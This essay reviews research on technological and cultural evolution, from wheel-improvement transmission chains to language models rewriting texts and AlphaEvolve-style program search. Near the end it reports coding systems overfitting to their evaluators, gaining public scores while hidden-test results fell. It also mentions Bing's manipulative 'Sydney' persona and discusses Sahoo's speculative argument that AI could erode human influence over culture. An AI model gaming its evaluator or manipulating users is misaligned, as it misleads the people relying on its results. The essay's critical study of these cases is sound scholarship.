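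*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes the usual reasoning behind these curves: cumulative output measures experience, and experienced makers find improvements. McNerney and colleagues must also use output as a stand-in for attempts at improvement, which their model counts but nobody records. Research spending or time might be a better stand-in. The formula is also ambiguous, because an exponent of 1/3 could mean that three components have to change together and γ is 1, or that components change separately and γ is 3. Since γ is hard to measure, we can't tell which from one curve.

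The model makes a prediction that researchers could test. Engineers already chart which parts of a product affect which others. If McNerney and colleagues are right, products whose parts are more entangled should have flatter cost curves on average. Finding this for a range of technologies would be much better evidence for the model than another good fit.

Even then, the model would be only partly evolutionary. It has blind trials and keeps the successful ones, as Campbell's theory of knowledge requires, but it contains just one design and one proposed replacement at a time, so there is no population of designs reproducing at different rates. McNerney and colleagues also acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than random attempts.

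### A wheel that got faster

Psychologists and anthropologists disagree about how much designers' intelligence contributes to technological progress. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi reported an experiment in which students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions. A wheel speeds up more easily if its weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the hub and towards the downhill side.

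The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two settings and the speeds they produced. The first students' wheels averaged 124 metres an hour on the final attempt, and the fifth students' averaged 146. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. The students' understanding didn't improve along with the wheels. After their attempts, they looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair was faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, when guessing would give 3.3.

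In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory. Only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both principles. People who inherited a theory about one principle understood that one better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying the kinds of wheel that would have taught them about the other. Their wheels improved no faster than those in the first 14 chains.

As in other transmission chains, selection acted only among each person's own attempts, not among people. Participants knew their last two settings would go to the next person, and part of their pay depended on how that person did, so they had a reason to finish with good settings.

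### Whether reasoning does the work

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that theories of how technology improves have neglected non-social skills in favour of imitation and teaching. They emphasize technical reasoning, the ability to reason about how physical objects behave. They would say that even someone who copies a tool faithfully needs some idea of which features matter.

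Their team in Lyon thought that the Lille test had failed to detect a gain in understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that the test offered a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that answer, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

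The objection is reasonable but probably doesn't explain the whole result. Somebody who understood everything and still chose "no difference" a third of the time would have scored nearly 7 out of 10, so a large gain should have been visible. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the study in Gothenburg with 90 participants and removed the "no difference" option. Test scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed.

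Högberg and colleagues blame the test, because participants practised building wheels but had to compare pictures of them. They also scored participants' written theories from 0 to 4, and the scores rose by about 0.4 points a generation over the first four generations. People with better theories tended to have faster wheels. This is good evidence that some understanding developed, but it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster, since people who inherit a fast wheel can work out from it what a good wheel looks like.

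In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested what reasoning contributes by making it useless in some chains of participants and comparing them with the rest. The two experiments had 900 participants. Some adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four abstract sliders that paid exactly what the matching wheel would have paid. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payments at random among the 20,736 possible settings, so there was no pattern to understand. The second experiment changed the task so that the obvious first guess, putting all the weights at the same distance, no longer gave people a head start.

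| | Gain per generation, first experiment | Gain per generation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheel | 1.2 pence | 0.7 pence |
| Sliders, same payments as the wheel | 1.6 pence | 1.0 pence |
| Sliders, shuffled payments | 1.3 pence | 1.0 pence |

Results improved in every condition, including the one where reasoning was useless. But participants with ordinary sliders earned more throughout than those with shuffled payments, by about 11 pence an attempt in the first experiment and 4 in the second, out of a possible 40. In the second experiment, most of this advantage came in the first three generations. After that, people were trying settings where a small mistake could stop the wheel from rolling at all, and a vague idea of how it worked helped less. Seeing a wheel instead of sliders made no reliable difference, which counts against Osiurak and Reynaud's emphasis on specifically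 technical reasoning.

Derex has taken a side in this dispute, but the design is fair and the result seems right for this task. However, it shows less about cumulative improvement than it appears to. With shuffled payments, a setting next to a good one is no better than any other, so participants could keep a lucky find but couldn't build on it. Participants also started with a finished wheel and four things to adjust, so the experiment didn't test how people invent something new. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that creating new technologies may demand more reasoning than improving existing ones.

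Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people can make good tools without fully understanding them. Saral and colleagues cite interviews with bow makers among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania. The bow makers had a limited understanding of what makes a bow efficient. A bow is harder to understand than the wheel because it has many features that affect one another.

Understanding probably matters more when circumstances change. Someone who has memorized a recipe can repeat it as long as the ingredients are the same, but *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that adapting a technique to new materials often requires knowing why it worked. People seem to adjust what they teach accordingly. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) found that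 participants in transmission chains more often passed on procedures when the environment was stable, and tended to pass on goals and causes when it varied.

There may also be a middle way between copying a solution and understanding it. Perez and Derex (2026), in *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave some of their 400 participants a predecessor's solution and others a simple rule of thumb. Both groups did better than their predecessors, but those with a rule of thumb explored more widely. If know-how often passes on in this form, people copy a way of searching for designs, and the designs may differ a lot from one generation to the next.

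### Cumulative or open-ended

Culture is cumulative if people keep improvements and build on them until the result exceeds what one person could invent alone. Chain experiments rarely test the last part of this definition. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports a task in which participants combined items to make new ones. People who worked alone over repeated sessions, for the same total time as a whole chain or group, did better than the chains and groups. Working alone may not have this advantage for real technologies, which can take more than a lifetime to develop, but improvement along a chain isn't enough to show that the chain has produced something one person couldn't.

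Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993 to explain why human culture is so much richer than that of other animals. Evidence from animals has since made the contrast less clear. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and grow more complex over time, and chimpanzees, which have been learning to use tools for thousands, perhaps millions, of years.

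Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to humans. They compared human culture with animal cultures, inherited chemical marks on DNA, and other effects parents have on their young. These systems can also accumulate changes, but Morgan told SciTechDaily that they eventually run into constraints and stop, while human culture "can accumulate but then it never has to stop". *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already linked the question of what makes human culture distinctive to research on evolution without an end point.

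In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) is more doubtful about the animal examples because they typically lack sustained increases in complexity. He also says that researchers have never agreed on what makes a culture cumulative. Some animals probably qualify if a few improvements are enough, but if improvements have to keep coming, "cumulative" means nearly the same as "open-ended" and much of the disagreement disappears.

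Open-endedness seems the more useful idea, but it is difficult to test because no record is long enough to show that a process never stops. Human culture has sometimes stagnated, as with the Acheulean hand-axe. People in Tasmania even lost complex tools, possibly because their population was too small and isolated to maintain them. So human culture may make open-ended growth possible without making it likely.

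*Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) explores when such evolution would happen. The model represents a society's technologies as a string of 0s and 1s, and its needs, problems and goals as another string. The more closely the two match, the more effective the technologies are. If the needs are 1011 and the technologies 1001, three of the four digits match, so effectiveness is 0.75. The society's resources are the length of the needs string times effectiveness, minus the length of the technology string times the shortfall (1 minus effectiveness). Here that is 4 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 2. With strings of 40 digits and the same effectiveness, resources would be 20.

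The society uses resources to try changing either string by removing, altering or adding a digit. It always adopts a change that improves the match. The strength of selection, between 0 and 1, determines how often it rejects other changes. At 0.9, for example, it still adopts one in ten changes that bring no improvement. A society that uses up its resources and its initial reserve of 100 collapses.

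| Selection on technologies | Selection on needs | What happened in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | All collapsed |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Most collapsed or stayed simple, but a few kept growing |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 11.4% lasted all 10,000 generations, the most for any setting |

About 98% of runs ended in collapse. With weak selection, technologies drifted away from needs. With very strong selection, technologies often matched needs so well that hardly any change was an improvement, and the society got stuck with a few simple technologies. Sustained growth required strong selection and enough random change to keep disturbing the match.

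The 98% depends on which settings the researchers chose to run, so it isn't an estimate for real societies. The model also assumes that longer lists of needs can always yield more resources, which makes unlimited growth possible from the start. It adds the idea that needs change as well as technologies. In Arthur and Polak's model the list of needs was fixed, so progress had to end once the circuits met them all.

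Needs sometimes change to fit technologies. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) gives the example of Sweden, where people drove on the left until 1967. Most of their cars were imports built for driving on the right, so the steering wheel was on the left. This made overtaking dangerous, and Sweden eventually switched to driving on the right instead of changing the cars. Jansson also describes how established technologies can prevent change, as when neighbouring countries keep different rail gauges because so much else depends on their existing tracks.

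Progress is harder to measure if needs change. Wright could compare the cost of an aeroplane with that of earlier ones of the same design, but a product that meets a new need has no earlier cost to compare it with.

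## Texts and programs copied by language models

With canoes, cornets and status updates, people chose what to copy, even if a computer then did the copying. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rewrite a story or change software without anyone choosing the words. They generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from huge amounts of writing. Some researchers who study cultural evolution have therefore begun to run their usual experiments with models instead of people.

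### Blackmore's third replicator

Susan Blackmore anticipated part of this in a 2008 lecture, where she proposed that machines were producing a third replicator after genes and memes. Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, defined it as "information copied, varied and selected by machine". She called it a teme, short for "technological meme", and later a treme. A machine must do all three. A phone that copies a photograph perfectly doesn't qualify, because a person took the photograph and decides whether to share it.

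Susan Blackmore argues that the products of one replicator become the copying machinery for the next. Genes produced brains that could imitate, and people with those brains built computers. In 2010 she thought people still did most of the varying and selecting. Her early signs of temes, her term for information that machines copy, vary and select, included search engines, spam websites generated by software, and computer viruses abandoned by their makers. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, a summary of a later lecture, reports her view that machines now copy, vary and select independently of humans, with advertising software as an example.

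Advertising is a doubtful example of selection by machines, because if the software keeps the advertisements that people click on, people are still doing the selecting. Copying, variation and selection are better checked separately, since a machine may copy and vary a text while people decide whether it spreads. Language models also copy differently from the computers that Blackmore described in 2010, whose exact reproduction of files she stressed. A model that retells a story writes a new version, much as Sperber's storytellers do.

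### Stories and programs passed along a chain

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave an early version of ChatGPT the material from five experiments with people. They asked it to shorten a story, then to shorten the result, for three steps in total. They ran five of these chains per experiment. The model tended to keep the same kinds of detail that people had. It kept more negative details than positive ones, by about 12 percentage points, and more social details than non-social ones, by 32. The largest gap, 52 points, was for threats. In a report on running shoes, for example, a warning about sprained ankles counted as a threat, while a remark that the fabric might smell was merely negative.

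Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the training text, which contains the kind of material people had already chosen to pass on. If they are right, past selection by people has become a bias in how machines transmit stories. Whether this counts as selection depends on the unit, as it does in chains of people. Details competed for space in a shorter version, but no story outcompeted another. Most of the change happened at the first step, and the stories stayed roughly the same after that.

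In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran much longer chains. They used six models, 20 human-written texts and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it). They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination, or 1,800 chains in total, and scored every text for length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

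To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process moves every text towards I/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 6 and s is 0.4 for difficulty, so the attractor is at 10 and has a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at 20 ends at 14 after 50 steps and should reach 11.6 after another 50. One that starts at 5 goes to 8 and then 9.2.

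The fitted lines implied an attractor for every model, instruction and property. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Starting from the same 20 texts, GPT-3.5 made them shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer.

Strength in this sense measures how little a chain's final score depends on its starting score, not how similar the final texts are to one another. If every chain ended at an unrelated random score, s would be 0 and the strength would be 1. This weakens the comparison between instructions, because a continuation would be expected to resemble the original less than a paraphrase would. The toxicity scores are better evidence of an attractor, because they clustered around one value. With two of the models, positivity scores clustered around two values, and a single fitted position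 could lie between them, where few texts end up.

Later studies found that repeated rewriting often leads to repeating texts. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains typically reach a fixed text or a short cycle if the model always picks the most probable next word. This is partly a result of the set-up, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and whose only input is the previous version, must loop once any version recurs.

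Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models repeatedly alter small programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain lasted 300 steps, and the researchers accepted every valid change, so there was no selection among programs. They counted distinct programs and also distinct structures. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing". In 87% of the 150 chains in their first experiment, the model produced fewer than 20 structures. They then ran 30 more chains for each of four instructions, with these average results:

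| How the program changed | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to make exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Model told to make minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Model told to restructure slightly | 44 | 16 |
| Model told to apply a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random code in place of a random part, no model | about 270 | about 143 |

Results also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini produced up to 301 when it reasoned before answering. However, the researchers ran only one chain for each model and instruction.

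Selection can't explain the lack of variety here. Attraction may explain it, but so may accurate copying, since a model asked for a small change may stay close to its starting program. An attractor should draw chains from different starting points to the same forms. Gurkan and colleagues cite a better example of attraction. Hintze and colleagues had models repeatedly turn text into images and images back into text, and the pictures from 700 chains converged on just 12 main motifs.

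### Models that learn from other models

The models in those chains didn't change. But text that models write also ends up on the web, where developers collect training material for later models. Training on that text can reduce variety by chance alone. Riis (2026) works out how in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, using much simpler models that choose each word based on the few words before it.

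If a word makes up a share p of all text, and a new batch contains M words, the chance that the word is missing from the batch is (1 − p)^M. In a batch of 10,000 words, a word with a share of one in 1,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disappearing. For a share of one in 10,000, the chance is 37%. On average a rare word's share stays the same, but once the word is gone, a model trained only on the new batch can't bring it back. Biologists call such random change drift, and it removes rare gene variants from small populations in the same way.

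Selection happens when people or software decide what to publish. Riis shows that if they publish whatever the models typically write, the text loses any structure that a model with a short memory couldn't reproduce. If they require something that a short-memory model can't supply, such as a correct proof, richer structure can last. These are theorems about simple models, and Riis doesn't claim that language models follow them exactly.

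*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes retraining experiments with real language models, including Llama 2. Over ten generations, five separate runs became more alike, and a standard measure of the difference between them fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Their final language had mostly subject–verb–object sentences, regular word forms and fewer kinds of construction. Drift alone should have made the runs grow apart, because each would have lost different rare forms by chance. The convergence suggests that attraction also influenced them.

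Models can also pass on outdated information. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) separates this problem from the loss of rare knowledge, which the theory of drift predicts. The problem of outdated information grows the faster the world changes.

### A population of programs

Program-search systems add competition, which chains lack. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the system has helped design faster ways to multiply matrices and found new solutions to open mathematical problems.

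The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. As *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains, the system then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, favouring good ones.
2. A language model reads the parent and proposes changes to some of its code.
3. The system applies the changes to produce a child program.
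4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
5. The system adds the child to the database, ranks the programs again and deletes some if the database is full.

Two of Lewontin's conditions are built into the method, since the model's changes supply variation and better programs become parents more often. The third, heredity, holds for the code, because a child keeps whatever the model didn't change. But a child may not inherit its parent's score, since one wrong character can stop even a child of the best program from running.

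Strong selection could let one family of programs take over the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two remedies. The system can keep separate populations, called islands, or preserve programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones, so that they don't all compete directly.

People decide what counts as success for AlphaEvolve's programs. Machines apply that standard automatically, but devising it may be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Because its programs succeed only by doing what people asked for, AlphaEvolve is more like Muir's hen breeding than like the mice in the barn. The programs still technically meet Blackmore's definition, because machines copy, vary and select them.

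### How much selection contributes

As in science, improvement could come from good guesses as well as from selection. Suppose that four programs score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and that the system makes two children from each of the best two. Exact copies would average 35, so selection alone raises the average from 25 to 35, but it can't produce anything better than 40. If the model's changes instead give the four children scores of 0, 28, 41 and 46, the average is only 28.75. In the Price equation, selection contributed +10 and the changes −6.25, yet the changes produced the program that scored 46, which is the only one the user cares about.

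In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 121 runs from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The records include every program's parent, its score and the prompt that produced it, information that students of culture usually lack. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the best program's line of descent typically had only six steps in mathematical tasks and four in programming contests, so most attempts were not part of that line.

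For each of 36 improvements, the researchers gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically scored 76% as high as the original. This suggests that the prompt and the model matter more than any particular lucky edit. The figure is hard to interpret without the parent programs' scores, though, because if a parent already scored 90% as high as the improved program, a typical new attempt was worse than the parent.

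The later rounds may not have achieved much in mathematics. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard search method with 24 trials. In 13 cases the result was at least as good as the run's final best program.

About 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This could be attraction working alongside selection, with models repeatedly returning to the same code. It could also mean that deleting those lines had been a mistake.

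Programs can also adapt to the evaluator instead of the underlying task. Hidden tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted in this way on at least 30% of the contest problems. On one problem, one system's changes raised its hidden-test rating by 1,606 points, while another system's changes lowered its rating by 1,610 points even though its public score had gone up.

Newer systems do more of the trial and error before a program enters the population. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a model runs its own experiments between formal evaluations, so some variants are rejected without ever entering the population, just as scientists reject some guesses without publishing them.

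### Machine culture and human interests

Machines and people shape culture together. In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues used the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or help to pass on, and argued that machines now affect cultural variation, transmission and selection. Image generators add new variants, Go-playing programs have led human players to try new strategies, and language models help pass on knowledge. Recommendation algorithms influence selection by choosing what people see.

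This account is better supported than Blackmore's, because it doesn't require machines to do everything without people. Jansson suggests that language models could preserve today's norms and biases, since they reproduce what they learned and so shape the training data of later models, but he、leaves open how they will affect cultural diversity. The chains of models can't answer that question, because they include no people who might get bored with a story or restore a missing detail. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes experiments closer to ordinary use, in which people and models work on the same story at different stages.

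*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a much stronger claim. Culture has depended at least weakly on human welfare, because practices that ruin a community have tended to disappear with it. Sahoo argues that this protection could fail if AI systems increasingly make cultural products, choose which ones spread and replace people as conversation partners. Sahoo calls the result "memetic capture", in which culture no longer mainly serves people or responds to their preferences, and they can't tell that this has happened. The argument builds on a 2025 warning by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture.

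The reasoning is plausible. Chain letters can already spread without benefiting their readers, and a variant that needed no human readers would be under even less selection pressure to benefit people. But this is a conjecture about where present trends could lead, and Sahoo offers no new data. AI companies still need people to pay for their products, so human preferences have considerable influence over what models produce.

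Sahoo's main example is Sydney, an emotional and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories about Sydney could then be used to train later models, and researchers could easily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly. Sahoo concludes that the training loop, rather than humans, spread Sydney. But users deliberately provoked it, and journalists wrote about it because readers were interested, so much of the selection came from human attention.

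The definition of memetic capture also makes it hard to test, because anyone who could show that it had happened would have recognized it. Sahoo's proposed index is more practical. It would measure how much of widely consumed culture people make, how much of its distribution they decide, how much they interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. These figures would be more informative separately than in the weighted sum Sahoo suggests, where a rise in one could hide a fall in another.

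Even if machines did a large share of the selecting, that wouldn't show that culture had stopped serving people, because the machines might select what people would have chosen anyway. A more direct test would be to give people and models the same texts, have each group select which to pass on, and compare the texts that survive.
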